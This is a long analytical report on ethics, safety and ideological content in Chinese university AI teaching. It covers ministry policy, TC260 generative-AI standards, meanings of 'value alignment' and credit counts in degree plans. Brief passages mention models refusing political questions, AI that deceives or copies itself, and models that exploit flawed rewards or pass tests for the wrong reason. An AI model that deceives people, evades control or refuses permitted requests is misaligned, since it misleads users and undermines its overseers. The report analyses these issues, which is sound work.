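Under China's policy of course-based ideological education (课程思政), lecturers are expected to include political and moral teaching in technical courses, and an assignment on AI ethics is one way to do it. The policy is separate from the dedicated politics courses (思政课程) that every student takes, although the two Chinese names contain the same words in reverse order. It can give AI lecturers a reason to spend class time on safety, but it can also lead them to present a settled political answer to a question that students might otherwise debate.

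### What the ministry asks of engineers

In a December 2016 speech, Xi Jinping said that politics courses should keep improving and that every other course should "guard its stretch of the canal" (quoted at the start of Tang Dehai, Li Xiaoying and Guo Xinwei, 2020, *“课程思政”三问*). The Chinese Ministry of Education turned this into a guideline for all universities on 28 May 2020. The guideline's central claim is that universities can't separate shaping students' values from teaching them knowledge and skills. The ministry says a great deal depends on the policy, including who will carry on the Party's cause and whether the country stays stable.

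A more practical reason to involve technical staff is that most lecturers would have no part in moral education if it stayed in the politics department. More than 80% of university teachers teach specialist subjects, according to China University of Petroleum-Beijing's *课程思政建设解读* (2023), a briefing on the guideline.

The guideline's instructions vary by discipline. Engineering courses should strengthen engineering ethics, teach a craftsman's care for quality and inspire students to serve the country through technology. An AI degree falls under engineering, so a class on why a chatbot flatters its users could count as engineering ethics, and a class on replacing American chips could count as service to the country. Either class could satisfy the guideline, so a lecturer could comply without mentioning alignment.

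The guideline spread quickly through engineering universities. Nanchang Hangkong University's planning office put it first in the June 2020 issue of its digest, *高教动态*, which also carried an article by Gong Jinlong on ideological education in "new engineering" degrees. Northwestern Polytechnical University's aeronautics school reprinted the guideline in a brochure.

### Writing it into a lesson

Under the guideline, universities should consider ideological content when they approve syllabi and evaluate lesson plans. Slides, laboratory work and assignments should also include it. A lecturer can record this content in the syllabus by listing a value objective with the knowledge and skill objectives at the top and noting an "ideological element" (思政元素) beside particular weeks.

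Suppose a machine-learning lecturer spends a week on evaluating classifiers, using a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model classifies 940 of 1,000 test images correctly. Students then sort the images by source and find that it got 864 of 900 right for big-city hospitals but only 76 of 100 for county hospitals. Each student writes a page on whether to release the model. The technical topic is error analysis, and the moral point is that engineers are responsible for groups of patients for whom a model works poorly, even if its overall accuracy is high.

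A second lesson might cover deep-learning frameworks, the software libraries used to build neural networks. Students repeat an earlier exercise in Huawei's MindSpore instead of PyTorch, which came from the American company Meta, and compare the two frameworks' speed, documentation and missing functions. The political point is technological self-reliance. Students learn something useful as long as they can conclude that PyTorch is better without losing marks. Otherwise, they learn to guess what the lecturer wants to hear.

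The lecturer could instead leave the X-ray class unchanged and open with five minutes on a slide about a patriotic scientist, which would fill the same box in the syllabus. Someone who read only the syllabus might not be able to tell the slide from the hospital exercise, which takes most of a class and changes how students judge a model.

### How officials assess it

Provinces added their own rules. Jiangsu's education department (江苏省教育厅, 2020) issued its version on 7 July, less than six weeks after the ministry's guideline. It wanted ideological content in every course (门门有思政) and published trial indicators for model universities, majors and courses. One indicator for model universities sets a minimum number of leadership meetings a year.

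The results count towards discipline rankings, undergraduate teaching evaluations, professional accreditation, teaching prizes, textbook awards and the national scheme for "first-class" majors, according to 江苏省教育厅 (the Jiangsu Provincial Department of Education). The department also planned special inspections and told funders of teaching research to give priority to projects on the policy. Deans who want their majors to do well may therefore raise the policy even with lecturers who have no interest in ideology.

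These incentives mostly reward what an inspector can check. An inspector can easily count meetings and syllabus entries, but can't easily find out whether a graduate will refuse to release an unsafe medical model five years later. The ministry anticipated part of the problem. Its guideline sensibly warns against "labelling" (贴标签) and against teaching that keeps the political and technical parts separate, but these warnings are weaker than the incentives.

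### Core socialist values as a test for models

AI students also encounter official values as a requirement for the systems they may later build. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued interim measures on generative AI. Wong and Fedasiuk explained in War on the Rocks in May 2026 that any model offered to the public must reflect "core socialist values". This requirement would not cover a model that students train for an assignment and never release.

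The core socialist values are 12 terms that the Party has promoted since 2012, among them prosperity, democracy, harmony, freedom, the rule of law and patriotism. They give engineers little guidance. "Harmony" and "freedom", for example, could favour opposite answers to the same question about a protest. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide to what approval involves for developers, similarly calls the interim measures as a whole relatively abstract.

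*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, lists 31 risks. The first group, violations of core socialist values, includes subversion, separatism and damage to the national image, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. Developers must build one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. When tested on a sample from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

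Without the second limit, a developer could pass by making the model refuse all political questions. Some of the questions the model should answer are about China's political system and history, so it has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way. Under the same document, developers should also watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. A class on the whole document would cover both censorship and loss of control.

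TC260 has since moved this work into national standards, which Geopolitechs describes as supporting documents for the interim measures. One of them covers training data. Georgetown's CSET notes in the introduction to its translation of the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, that the draft's idea of safety extends from people's physical safety to censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

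### Three meanings of value alignment

The Chinese term 价值对齐 ("value alignment") can therefore refer to quite different goals. The university's AI tutor shows how a class would test for each goal.

| Meaning | Who sets the standard | A test of the AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Following human intent | Developers and users | Does it correct a wrong answer when the student would prefer praise? |
| Reflecting social values | A community, whose members may disagree | Does it give men and women equally ambitious career advice? |
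| Meeting political requirements | The Party and the state | Does it refuse the questions on the refusal list and answer the others acceptably? |

RLHF can train a model to give answers that are more honest, kinder or closer to the official account, depending on which answers the human raters prefer. The training process is largely the same in each case, so a student who learns the method to reduce flattery also learns most of what a company needs to train for political compliance.

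The goals of developers and users can also conflict. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) asked the Chinese model Kimi K3 what happened in China on 4 June 1989, and the model suggested changing the subject. It did the same when HRIC asked it to evaluate Xi Jinping, but gave a direct and detailed evaluation of Donald Trump. If the developers intended this, the model is aligned with them and with the regulator but not with the user who asked. Defining alignment as doing what "developers or users intend" leaves open whose intentions should prevail.

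In the "AI + Education" plan, the Chinese Ministry of Education and its partners call for better value alignment in education models but don't define "value alignment". They also call for large models made for ideological and political education and for national collections of text on the subject. Together with the plan's provisions for reviewing generated content, this suggests that the term is meant at least partly in its political sense. It may also be meant in its technical sense, since the ministry would need AI tutors to follow their instructions too.

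When a syllabus lists only 价值对齐 for a week, the exercises can show which meaning the lecturer intends. If students compare answers for honesty and helpfulness, the class is about human intent, and if they survey what different groups consider fair, it is about social values. An exercise based on TC260's 31 risks would cover political requirements as well as discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct.

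### The July 2026 study of technical standards

*Authoritarian Innovation*, a study published by the Resilience Innovation Lab on 13 July 2026, examines political requirements in China's technical standards. HRIC credits it jointly to the lab and the Strategic China Policy Group. The researchers analysed public policy documents and company announcements from 2013 to 2026, according to United Daily News's *研究：大陸將政治內容管控嵌入AI模型* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on Radio France Internationale.

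They found that the framework treats departures from the official narrative as "content security" risks. The standards set tasks for managing these risks at each stage of a model's development: choosing training data, labelling it, shaping the model's behaviour, testing applications and tracing content back to its source. In their account, most political control happens before a user types anything. They also see a weakness in the system, because Chinese models still learn heavily from English and other Western text, and officials worry that the models will absorb Western values from it.

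Sites of Conscience's *Resilience Innovation Lab (RIL)* describes the lab as a London group that researchers and human rights defenders founded in 2023 to strengthen democratic resilience in repressive settings, so it has a clear point of view. But CSET read the draft standard on training data in much the same way, so the central finding doesn't depend on trusting the lab. The more serious limit is that a study of documents shows what the state wants from developers but not what developers do. CSET (2025) considers it unclear how far companies will follow the standards while they rush to release new models.

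HRIC's questions to Kimi K3 show compliance in one model on a few topics. HRIC also reports a broader comparison by Meta's Oversight Board, which tested ten leading models, some from outside China. The board found that the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, compared with 14% for more permissive ones. Models can evidently pick up some of this caution without going through a Chinese regulator's approval process.

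Learning the standards is also job training for Chinese AI students. Graduates who join a chatbot company may have to label data or write test questions under the standards, so a course that explained the procedure would be useful at work. The lecturer would determine whether the course also taught students to ask who chose the categories and why. A lecturer who set HRIC's question about 1989 as homework would be taking a real risk.

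### National Security Education

Universities also teach official views of security in a compulsory course called National Security Education (国家安全教育). Under a 2020 outline, they must offer it as a foundation course worth at least one credit and hold at least two hours of themed teaching each academic year. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *它山之石资料汇编* (2025), a digest of higher-education news, reports that Anhui Normal University requires students in every major to take a one-credit, 17-hour course, starting with the 2024 intake. Liaocheng University's version takes 16 hours and began with the 2025 intake.

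Universities differ more in how they teach the course than in how much credit they give for it. East China University of Science and Technology combines lectures with online units on 14 fields of security, including the economy, networks and biology. It also includes site visits and social surveys. Fuzhou University mixes online and classroom teaching and uses the ministry's common textbook, *国家安全教育大学生读本*.

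None of the course details in the digest mentions AI. The subject would fit most easily into a unit on networks or technology, because the holistic national security doctrine, which the course follows, covers both. But if a 16-hour course divided its time evenly among 14 fields, each would get just over one class hour. A lecturer could explain deepfakes and data leaks in that time, but hardly how developers find out whether a model is deceiving them.

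### Purpose, formality and open argument

Defenders of course-based ideological education have a good argument when the subject is AI. A programmer who can raise a medical model's accuracy but never asks which patients it fails has missed part of the job. It makes sense for the machine-learning lecturer to teach this, because someone from the politics department may not know where the errors are likely to be. The policy also gives that lecturer an official reason to spend an hour on it.

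The evidence that students value such teaching is weaker. In its report on undergraduate teaching in 2020, the Chinese Ministry of Education put students' satisfaction with politics courses above 90%, up 18 percentage points from 2015. That figure covers only the dedicated courses, so it doesn't measure what students think of a value objective in a machine-learning class. Students may also hesitate to say in an official survey that they dislike politics lessons.

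Some of the sharpest criticism comes from scholars who support the policy. Jin Yule and Zhang Liang (2021), in *要认真对待高校课程思政的“泛意识形态化”倾向*, describe lecturers who awkwardly insert political material into their courses, which makes the teaching formalistic, false or dogmatic. They call this "pan-ideologisation". They think it happens because lecturers assume that ideology has no inner connection with the subject and must be added from outside. They want lecturers to start from the values already present in the knowledge they teach, as the hospital exercise does, unlike the slide about the scientist. They also thought the trend had not yet done great harm.

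Some of the confusion may come from the policy itself. Tang, Li and Guo count six ways scholars define course-based ideological education, including as a type of course, a teaching method and a general philosophy of education. They warn against turning other courses into politics courses, and equally against turning politics courses into something else. Specialists disagree on what the term means, so an AI lecturer who has to fill in the syllabus box can't be expected to settle the question.

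The objection that the policy crowds out open argument is more serious, because better lesson design wouldn't answer it. Students can argue freely about whether to release the X-ray model, since the state has no fixed position on it. They have much less room to argue about whether a chatbot should criticise the Party, because the technical standards class such criticism as a safety failure. This evidence comes from rules and models, so it shows only indirectly what happens in classrooms, where a confident lecturer may allow more debate than the documents suggest. But an AI ethics class that discusses bias in hospitals and avoids political censorship would leave out one of the main value choices its graduates will have to build into Chinese models.

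## Ethics and safety in the undergraduate AI major

Students in the undergraduate AI major are more likely than most to build AI models for a living. Their training plans usually list respect for professional ethics as a goal for graduates, but a student can't tell from that goal which course will teach it. Two AI programmes at Tsinghua University publish full course lists, and neither requires a course on AI ethics, AI security or alignment.

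### From 35 universities to more than 600

The major (catalogue code 080717T) is a four-year engineering degree. The ministry gave the first 35 approvals in 2019, and more than 600 universities offered the major by 2026, according to ministry data in *Universities cater to AI study demand* (Zou, 2026). Zou dates the first batch to 2018, probably because the ministry names each round after the year in which universities apply and announces the results the following spring. China had 1,365 ordinary undergraduate institutions in mid-2025, according to a Guangming Daily article reprinted in Hangzhou Normal University's digest *高教动态* (2026), so about 44% of them now offer the major.

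The AI major's code, 080717T, helps explain this speed. It lacks the K that marks a state-controlled major, so a forestry university can add the major fairly easily. In the government's list of approvals for 2024 on gov.cn, Beijing Forestry University gains an AI major under this code, while Beijing Jiaotong University gains a cyberspace security major under 080911TK.

Peking University, which was not in the first group, opened an experimental AI class in January 2021. That March it applied to the ministry to offer the major, naming the AI researcher Zhu Songchun as head.

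At least 90 of China's elite "Double First-Class" universities now have an AI school. Zou cites a finding by the research institute MyCOS that such schools often combine existing programmes in computer science, big data and automation. A school formed this way has plenty of people who can teach optimisation but may have no one who works on ethics.

The people who designed the degree may also have seen ethics as someone else's subject. In *南京大学人工智能本科专业教育培养体系的设计*, Shen Furao (2023), a professor at Nanjing University's AI school, distinguished the AI major, which aims at tools that reduce mental work, from a neighbouring major in intelligent science, which aims at machines with minds and intentions of their own. He compared AI to building a useful aeroplane and intelligent science to studying real birds. His slides put research ethics under intelligent science only, along with Stephen Hawking's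 warning that AI might end human civilisation.

That division was already doubtful when Shen presented it in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. A university's AI tutor can learn to flatter students without having a mind, and the engineers who train it need to understand why this happens.

### The graduate discipline and its 600,000 students

Intelligent Science and Technology (智能科学与技术) is also the name of a graduate discipline, which is easy to confuse with the undergraduate AI major. Peking University's 2023 admissions list placed it under computer science, with the code 081220. The 2026 list gives it its own code, 140500, where 14 stands for interdisciplinary fields.

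The university's School of Intelligence also went from eleven research areas in 2023 to nine for 2026. The list no longer includes information security and network intelligence, and none of the nine areas has ethics or alignment in its name. A student could still work on alignment under machine learning or natural language processing if a supervisor agreed.

At a press conference on 10 April 2026, Zhou Dawang, head of the education ministry's science and technology department, gave figures that journalists could easily mistake for the size of the AI major. *教育部:智能科学与技术一级学科硕博士授权点已近2000个* (Chen Quan, 2026) reports that China had created the graduate discipline and had nearly 2,000 "related" (相关) authorisations to award master's and doctoral degrees. Zhou put enrolment at over 600,000 and annual graduates at nearly 100,000.

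In the headline, all 2,000 authorisations belong to the one discipline, but Zhou used the broader word "related" and didn't define it. If the 600,000 students belong to those 2,000 authorisations, each has about 300 students. Peking University's School of Intelligence planned to admit 17 master's students to the discipline in 2026, so the student total almost certainly includes computing and other neighbouring fields. That total is also about six times the number of yearly graduates, a high ratio for degrees that mostly last three or four years. Rapid growth or the inclusion of other students could explain part of this.

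Read cautiously, the figure means that over 600,000 students are in degrees the ministry considers related to AI, mainly at graduate level. It doesn't show how many undergraduates are in the AI major, or how many students in either group learn about safety.

### Teaching standards, accreditation and the 101 Plan

The 2018 teaching standard for the electronic information class governs the AI major, unless the ministry has since issued a separate standard for AI. Computing is a different class (0809) with its own standard.

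Universities do not fully separate AI from computing. The Beijing Institute of Technology's 2025 plan for the AI major requires graduates to solve "complex computer engineering problems" (复杂计算机工程问题), wording that suggests the drafters started from a computing degree.

Engineering accreditation has had a more visible influence on the plans. Accreditation in China follows the Washington Accord, under which countries recognise each other's engineering degrees. A department sets aims for graduates about five years into their careers. It turns these aims into abilities that every student must have at graduation, splits those into smaller indicators, and links each indicator to courses. Assessed work in those courses serves as evidence that students have the required abilities.

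The abilities include judging a project's effects on society and following professional ethics. A department can satisfy both without teaching alignment, as it can with the ethics aim in the Karamay plan.

The ministry's 101 Plan improves core courses and their textbooks, starting with computing. *人工智能及其交叉人才培养* (Chen Jingyuan, Zhejiang University, 2023) discusses the plan together with one course, Introduction to AI (人工智能引论). Work on the plan continues, and China University of Mining and Technology's planning digest recorded a progress meeting in April 2026. Because the plan improves individual courses, it could more easily add an ethics chapter to a shared textbook than a required ethics course to a degree.

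Ethics has been a minor theme in the ministry's other work on AI teaching. The Hangzhou digest lists 80 model cases of AI in higher education that the ministry selected between April 2024 and October 2025. The only title that mentions ethics is Shanghai Jiao Tong University's "AI-enabled immersive teaching of engineering ethics". Judging by the title, this case uses AI as a tool to teach engineering ethics.

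### What the training plans promise

Most plans include ethics in their aims. In its 2023 plan, Hebei University of Technology wants graduates to practise AI according to engineering ethics and to consider AI's effects on society, health, safety, law, culture and the environment. The Beijing Institute of Technology wants its graduates to understand AI projects in terms of law, ethics, society, the environment, *anquan* and economics. It doesn't specify which sense of *anquan* it means, and for an engineering project the word could easily mean accident prevention.

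The Harbin Institute of Technology's plan for a related degree in mathematics and intelligent science puts ethics closer to the technical work. Its system design requirement includes engineering ethics, and the systems must meet the standard of 智能向善 ("AI for good"). If lecturers enforced this standard, they would mark a student's design partly on who it might harm.

By contrast, the opening aims in Xi'an Jiaotong University's published plan cover scientific literacy, innovation, systems thinking and an international outlook, but don't mention ethics. This is weak evidence about its teaching, since a university can teach ethics without listing it as an aim.

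The reverse also happens, and two plans from Guangdong province suggest how. The first aim in South China University of Technology's plan covers AI's potential effects on society, then AI law, then professional ethics. The first aim in the 2025 plan of Guangdong University of Finance and Economics, a provincial university, covers the same topics in the same order and in similar words. The plans' other three aims also match closely. One department may have borrowed from the other, or both may have used a common template. Either way, the aim doesn't show that anyone at the second university thought hard about teaching AI ethics.

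The provincial university's 2023 plan was more specific. It required students to understand the basics of society, safety, health, ethics and law and how these interact with AI systems, "especially AI ethics" (特别是人工智能伦理). A lecturer can test that knowledge in an exam. The 2025 aim is for graduates to assess AI's effects on society accurately, which is more ambitious and much harder to check.

### Counting the credits at Tsinghua

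Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences publishes plans that list every required course and its credits. Both of its AI programmes award computer science degrees, so neither is formally the AI major (080717T), but most of the specialist courses are ones an AI student elsewhere would expect.

Students on the AI track in Tsinghua's 2023 plan need 151 credits:

| Part of the degree | Credits | Share |
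|---|---|---|
| Political courses | 18 | 11.9% |
| Military theory and training | 4 | 2.6% |
| Sport, languages, writing and general electives | 25 | 16.6% |
| Mathematics and physics | 29 | 19.2% |
| AI and computing courses | 40 | 26.5% |
| Practical work and thesis | 35 | 23.2% |

The 40 credits of AI and computing include machine learning, deep learning, computer vision, natural language processing and a six-credit project that combines AI with another field. None of these courses has ethics, safety or alignment in its title, although the plan says students should gain an understanding of professional responsibility and ethics from the degree. A three-credit political course covers ideology, morality and law, but students in every subject take it.

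A search of the plan for 安全 does find a required course, worth 2 credits. The arithmetic is

2 ÷ 151 = 0.013, or 1.3%

so a quick survey could report that 1.3% of the degree covers AI safety. But the course is 类型安全的前后端系统实践, a practical class in building type-safe software. Type safety means that the programming language catches mistakes such as adding a name to a number. It is useful, but it has nothing to do with whether an AI model pursues the right goal.

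Tsinghua's 2022 plan for its AI class, with 150 credits, gives much the same result. Its electives include cryptography, a traditional security subject worth 4 credits, or 2.7% of the degree. By 2023 the institute had replaced two practical courses, on data structures and robotics, with the type-safety class and one on speeding up AI computations, but it had not added an ethics course.

These counts cover only what students must take. A Tsinghua student could choose an ethics course as part of the 11 credits of general electives. Students with a place in a graduate programme may also take a three-credit graduate course on cyberspace security technology early, although it doesn't count towards the 151 credits. If the natural language processing lecturer spent two of 16 weeks on RLHF, that would be 0.375 of a credit, or about 0.25% of the degree.

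### Two other ways to include ethics

Peking University's experimental class in general AI, the Tong Class, has included a course called AI Ethics and Governance (人工智能伦理与治理). Law professors taught it, according to a university profile of the class from about 2022. One student said it made him feel like a policymaker, a regulator and a supplier of technology all at once. The profile praises the course but doesn't give the number of credits or indicate whether it was required.

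Zhu, who founded the class, divides AI into six fields and thinks a person must master all of them to count as an AI specialist: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, robotics, machine learning, and multi-agent systems. Ethics falls outside these fields, under "AI + law", one of the curriculum's combinations of AI with other subjects. Law professors can explain who is liable for a harmful chatbot better than most engineers can, but they are less likely to show students how the training reward made it harmful.

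HKUST (Guangzhou) instead links ethics to a technical course, *AIAA1010* (2026), but none of the lecture titles mentions ethics or safety. The university, the mainland sister institution of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, requires all its AI majors to take this one-credit introduction. The spring 2026 syllabus has 13 lectures of 50 minutes, on topics from quantum computing to robots. The lectures on interpretable AI and on the stages of training a language model could touch on alignment.

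The syllabus links the course to three outcomes for the whole degree. One is that students learn to recognise their professional responsibilities and make judgments "based on legal and ethical principles". The course is meant to achieve this outcome through the goal of understanding robotics, computer vision, language processing, optimisation, machine learning and speech processing. Homework, mainly multiple-choice questions, makes up 80% of the mark, and attendance and participation make up the rest. A student could therefore pass without answering any questions about ethics, and the university's records would still show the course contributing to the ethics outcome.

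It is only one course, and students may study ethics properly elsewhere in the degree. The table puts it beside the other programmes.

| Programme | Where ethics, security or alignment appears | Required? | Credits and share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua AI class, 2022 | Cryptography | No | 4 of 150 (2.7%) if chosen |
| Tsinghua AI track, 2023 | General aim only | No course | 0 of 151 |
| Peking Tong Class, about 2022 | AI Ethics and Governance | Not stated | Not stated |
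| HKUST (Guangzhou), 2026 | Outcome linked to a technical course | Yes | 1 credit for the whole course |
| Guangdong University of Finance and Economics, 2025 | First aim of the degree | Aim for all graduates | An aim has no credits |

### A separate course or a week in each

A required course has the advantage that students can't graduate without it. A 2-credit course provides about 32 class hours and takes up 1.3% of a 150-credit degree, the same as military theory at Tsinghua. Someone has to teach it and write an exam, and an outsider can check that it exists.

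Lack of space is a weaker objection to adding a course in the third year than in the first. Tsinghua's 2023 plan recommends 29 credits in the spring of the first year, when another course would be a real burden, and at least 14 in the autumn of the third year. By then students have also taken machine learning and can study a model's failures in some detail.

The worry that a course would date quickly is better founded. Zou reports that Jin Li, the president of Fudan University, warned in April 2026 that AI models change every few months, and that he wants universities to train people who can adapt to unfamiliar fields. A course built around one company's safety methods could be out of date before its students graduate. A course on how to design a test for a model, and how a model might pass it for the wrong reason, should stay useful longer.

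Spreading ethics across technical courses lets students learn it alongside their practical work. A deep learning lecturer can have students train a model on a flawed reward and watch it go wrong, which a law professor probably can't. Five courses on Tsinghua's AI track would suit this approach: AI principles, machine learning, deep learning, computer vision and language processing. Together they are worth 16 credits, so if each gave one week in 16 to safety or ethics, students would get the equivalent of one credit, or 0.7% of the degree.

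Those five weeks would need a coordinator. Without one, each lecturer might show the same example of a biased face-recognition system, and nobody would cover deception or loss of control. The five weeks would also be the easiest to cut when a lecturer fell behind. The HKUST (Guangzhou) syllabus also suggests that a department can record ethics as part of a technical course without setting any work on it.

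A short required course is the better starting point for a university that teaches no ethics or safety, either in a separate course or within technical ones, because it guarantees that every student learns the basics. For alignment, though, the technical courses matter more, since students need to train models to understand how training goes wrong. The "AI + Education" plan gives departments some justification for trying both, because it calls for frontier courses that are "short, practical and new" (短实新). A department could start with one credit on ethics and alignment in the third year, plus a marked exercise in machine learning.

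Tsinghua's AI students also take a nine-credit research project in the autumn of their fourth year. Without adding credits to the degree, a supervisor could ask them to write an ethics review application for the project and to test their own model for behaviour that its training rewarded by mistake.

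## General AI courses for all students

Most Chinese students will never study machine learning in depth, but more and more of them take a general AI course (人工智能通识课), an introduction for students of every major. For a future doctor or civil servant, it may be the only university class in which a lecturer explains how AI can go wrong. Ethics takes up 6% to 10% of the timetable in three such courses, run by Jiangsu province, Beijing Normal University and Sichuan University, and alignment does not appear in any of the three outlines.

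### What the 2026 plan requires

The "AI + Education" plan from the Chinese Ministry of Education and its partners aims to make AI a public foundational course (公共基础课), which, like English, students take whatever their major. China Daily's *China aims to build an AI literacy system* (2026) puts this more strongly, reporting that universities "are required to make AI a basic public course".

The ministry's wording is weaker than a requirement. The Chinese text uses the verb 推动, meaning to promote or push forward, which CSET translates here as "efforts shall be made". The ministry uses the same verb for its hope that all students will master some knowledge of AI, where CSET translates it as "encouraged". A university that offered AI only as an elective would not be following the plan, but it wouldn't be breaking a rule.

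The plan sets firmer expectations for primary and secondary schools, with no equivalent for universities. These schools should offer AI courses "fully, in sufficient quantity, and with high quality", and local guidelines should set the class hours for each stage.

The section on implementation requires every locality and school, including universities, to put "AI + Education" in its development plan and write an implementation plan that suits its circumstances. A general AI course would be an obvious part of such a plan. South China Normal University had already written a similar plan in October 2025. It promises general AI courses at several levels across the university's four campuses, which are meant to develop students' ethical awareness (华南师范大学, 2025). The plan also promises 340 smart classrooms and 100 model "AI+" courses, but it sets no number of hours for the general courses or for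 ethics.

The "AI + Education" plan calls for even less teaching on safety. Its passage on the foundational course mentions neither safety nor ethics. The plan lists "AI for good" among its guiding principles and later calls for more research on AI ethics. Its item on a "security barrier" covers the AI that schools use, not what students should learn about safety.

### Courses that came before the plan

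Many universities had started general AI courses by the time the ministry acted. Sichuan University taught its first trial class in October 2024. The national association for basic computing education published a specification for general AI courses that November, and Xinjiang University began a compulsory course in February 2025.

The new course often replaces part or all of the common computing course that Chinese universities have long taught to students of all majors, which helps explain the speed of the change. In *高校人工智能通识课改革探讨与系列教材建设经验分享*, a talk to other lecturers, Lin Ziyu (2026), a computer scientist at Xiamen University, describes two options. A university can replace the old course's outdated lessons on Windows and Office with AI, or it can start a separate AI course. The first option uses hours already in the training plan, so no other department has to give any up.

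Jiangsu's education authorities chose a quicker method, a series of live broadcasts. 江苏省教育网络安全和信息化领导小组办公室's *关于开设2024—2025学年第一期高等教育人工智能通识课的通知* (2024), issued on 4 December, announced 12 lessons of 50 minutes for students at all the province's universities, starting two days later. Students could watch on a website or WeChat. The province asked universities to publicise the course and guide students to watch on their own. The notice doesn't mention credits or an exam.

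Neighbouring Zhejiang went further in autumn 2025, when its universities introduced general AI courses at different levels for all first-year undergraduates, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang expands AI courses to all university freshmen* (2025). The Hangzhou government's copy of the article adds that the province had 25 shared courses and that 66 universities had released over 100 of their own. Shaoxing University's general AI course is called Python Programming. Its students count towards the province's full coverage, though a programming course need not include any ethics.

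*国内外人工智能通识课程建设实践* (Fang Wei, Jiangnan University, 2026) contrasts two ways of organising the courses. In what Fang calls the Beijing model, the city government leads and universities share lecturers and materials. All of Beijing's city-run public undergraduate universities now offer a general AI course. About 61,000 new students took it in 2024–25 and another 58,000 in autumn 2025. In the Nanjing model, a university designs its own system around a strong AI school.

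The designs differ most in how much they require:

| Course | Hours | Credits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu broadcasts, 2024–25 | 12 lessons | None stated | Voluntary |
| Nanjing University core course | 12 lectures and 1 practical; students attend at least 8 | Pass or fail | Compulsory for new undergraduates |
| Fudan University | Varies by course | Varies by course | Choice of more than 100 courses |
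| Beihang University | Not stated | Not stated | Compulsory for all undergraduates |
| Beijing Normal University | 32 | 2 | For all undergraduates |
| Sichuan University | 32 | 2 | For students outside computing |
| Renmin University of China | Not stated | Not stated | Open to all undergraduates |

Fudan's is the loosest of the university designs. In 2024 it set out to reach every undergraduate and graduate student within a year by offering at least 100 AI courses, and it said it would drop those that fell below standard. Its president, Jin Li, told reporters in April 2026 that more than 13,000 students had taken the courses. Students could count toward the goal while learning quite different things, such as AI law or image recognition.

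Beihang, an engineering university in Beijing, has a single compulsory course, Introduction to AI. The lectures cover machine learning, computer vision and language models, with some neuroscience and a discussion of AI *anquan* and ethics, according to a survey of courses printed alongside *人人学AI，怎么教才对* (Ji Yuya 纪驭亚, Zhejiang Daily, 2025). In the practical classes, humanities students analyse a news classifier and a translation tool, while engineers work on problems such as self-driving.

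Renmin University of China, which is known for the humanities and social sciences, aims its course at students in those fields. According to its short description, *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for the New Liberal Arts* (2025) will broaden their horizons and teach them current trends and basic AI methods. The description does not mention ethics.

A general AI course can also be one elective among many. Nanjing Medical University's list of online courses for spring 2026, *2025-2026学年第二学期智慧树、超星尔雅平台在线课程汇总表*, includes one worth 2 credits, the same as a course on the classical novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*.

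### Counting the ethics lessons

Jiangsu published its whole timetable, so it is possible to count what students would hear if they watched every lesson:

| Lessons | Part of the course | Ethics or safety content |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Introduction to AI | None listed |
| 3–7 | How the algorithms work | Lesson 3 names *anquan* as a design principle |
| 8 | Programming languages and tools | None listed |
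| 9 | Large language models | "Challenges", without details |
| 10–11 | AI in communications and vision | Better data security as a benefit of AI |
| 12 | Ethics and the rule of law | Ethics, law and responsibility, with future trends |

Only the last lesson is mainly about ethics, so the share is

1 ÷ 12 = 0.083, or 8.3%

Counting all of lesson 12 as ethics, or 8.3% of the course, is probably generous. The lesson's official title is "AI's interdisciplinary creative exploration and future trends", and its description ends with the prospect of an age of infinite possibilities. If the lecturer spent half the lesson on ethics, the topic would get 25 of the course's 600 minutes, or 4.2%. Counting all of lesson 3 as well as lesson 12 would raise the share to 16.7%, but lesson 3's description only lists *anquan* alongside modular design and the ability to expand a system.

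The province gave values a much larger place in its aims than in its lessons. "Technology for good" (科技向善) is one of four aims, along with learning to think in AI terms, understanding the basic logic of AI and connecting different disciplines. The five lessons on algorithms cover the basic logic, while "technology for good" shares one lesson with predictions about the future.

The ethics share is smaller at Beijing Normal University, although the course is much longer. The university's *人工智能通识教育* (2026) divides 32 hours into eight modules. The last module, AI ethics and social governance, lasts two hours, or 6.3% of the course. The eight hours of practical work all belong to four technical modules. If only the 24 lecture hours are counted, ethics makes up 8.3%, the same share as in Jiangsu.

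Sichuan University devotes one of the ten lectures in its course to ethics, under the title "Towards good: developing human-centred AI". In *多元学科融合，创新实践驱动*, Zhao Qijun (2026) lists the lectures but not their lengths. If they are equally long, students get about 3.2 hours of ethics in a 32-hour course. In the version for science, engineering and medical students, the ethics lecture comes second, before any of the practical work, so students can apply it in their projects. Sichuan also describes "AI ethics and *anquan*" as one of the course's four content areas, so here too ethics looks more prominent in the design than in the timetable.

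Some courses may offer far less. *XX大学本科生课程教学大纲* (2025), a model syllabus on Xi'an Jiaotong University's website, leaves the university's name blank for others to fill in. It sets 56 hours of teaching for 3 credits. "AI and social ethics" is one of four topics in a two-hour introduction, so it would get about half an hour, or 0.9% of the course. The syllabus recommends two more hours on ethics and law outside class, which don't count towards the 56. Under its first course objective, students should still pay attention to the safety, privacy and legal risks of AI systems.

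Counting lectures can also understate a topic's share of a course, as it does at Nanjing University. The university's core course has 13 sessions, one of which (7.7%) is a lecture called "AI and human society". Students must attend this lecture but can skip several of the others, so it makes up 12.5% of the course for a student who attends only the minimum of eight sessions. The lecture may cover a good deal besides ethics.

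These counts leave out ethics that comes up in technical lessons. At Beijing Normal University, for example, the practical work for humanities students includes analysing algorithmic bias, and trainee teachers look for false statements by language models. The counts would also be wrong if lecturers departed from the outline or shortened the last topic when they ran late.

### What the ethics unit contains

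Privacy is the most common topic. Jiangsu's notice lists it with legal responsibility and the effect of AI on jobs. Sichuan covers privacy leaks, discrimination by AI, systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect, deepfakes, and copyright ownership of AI-generated work. Students there role-play, debate, and discuss cases in small groups.

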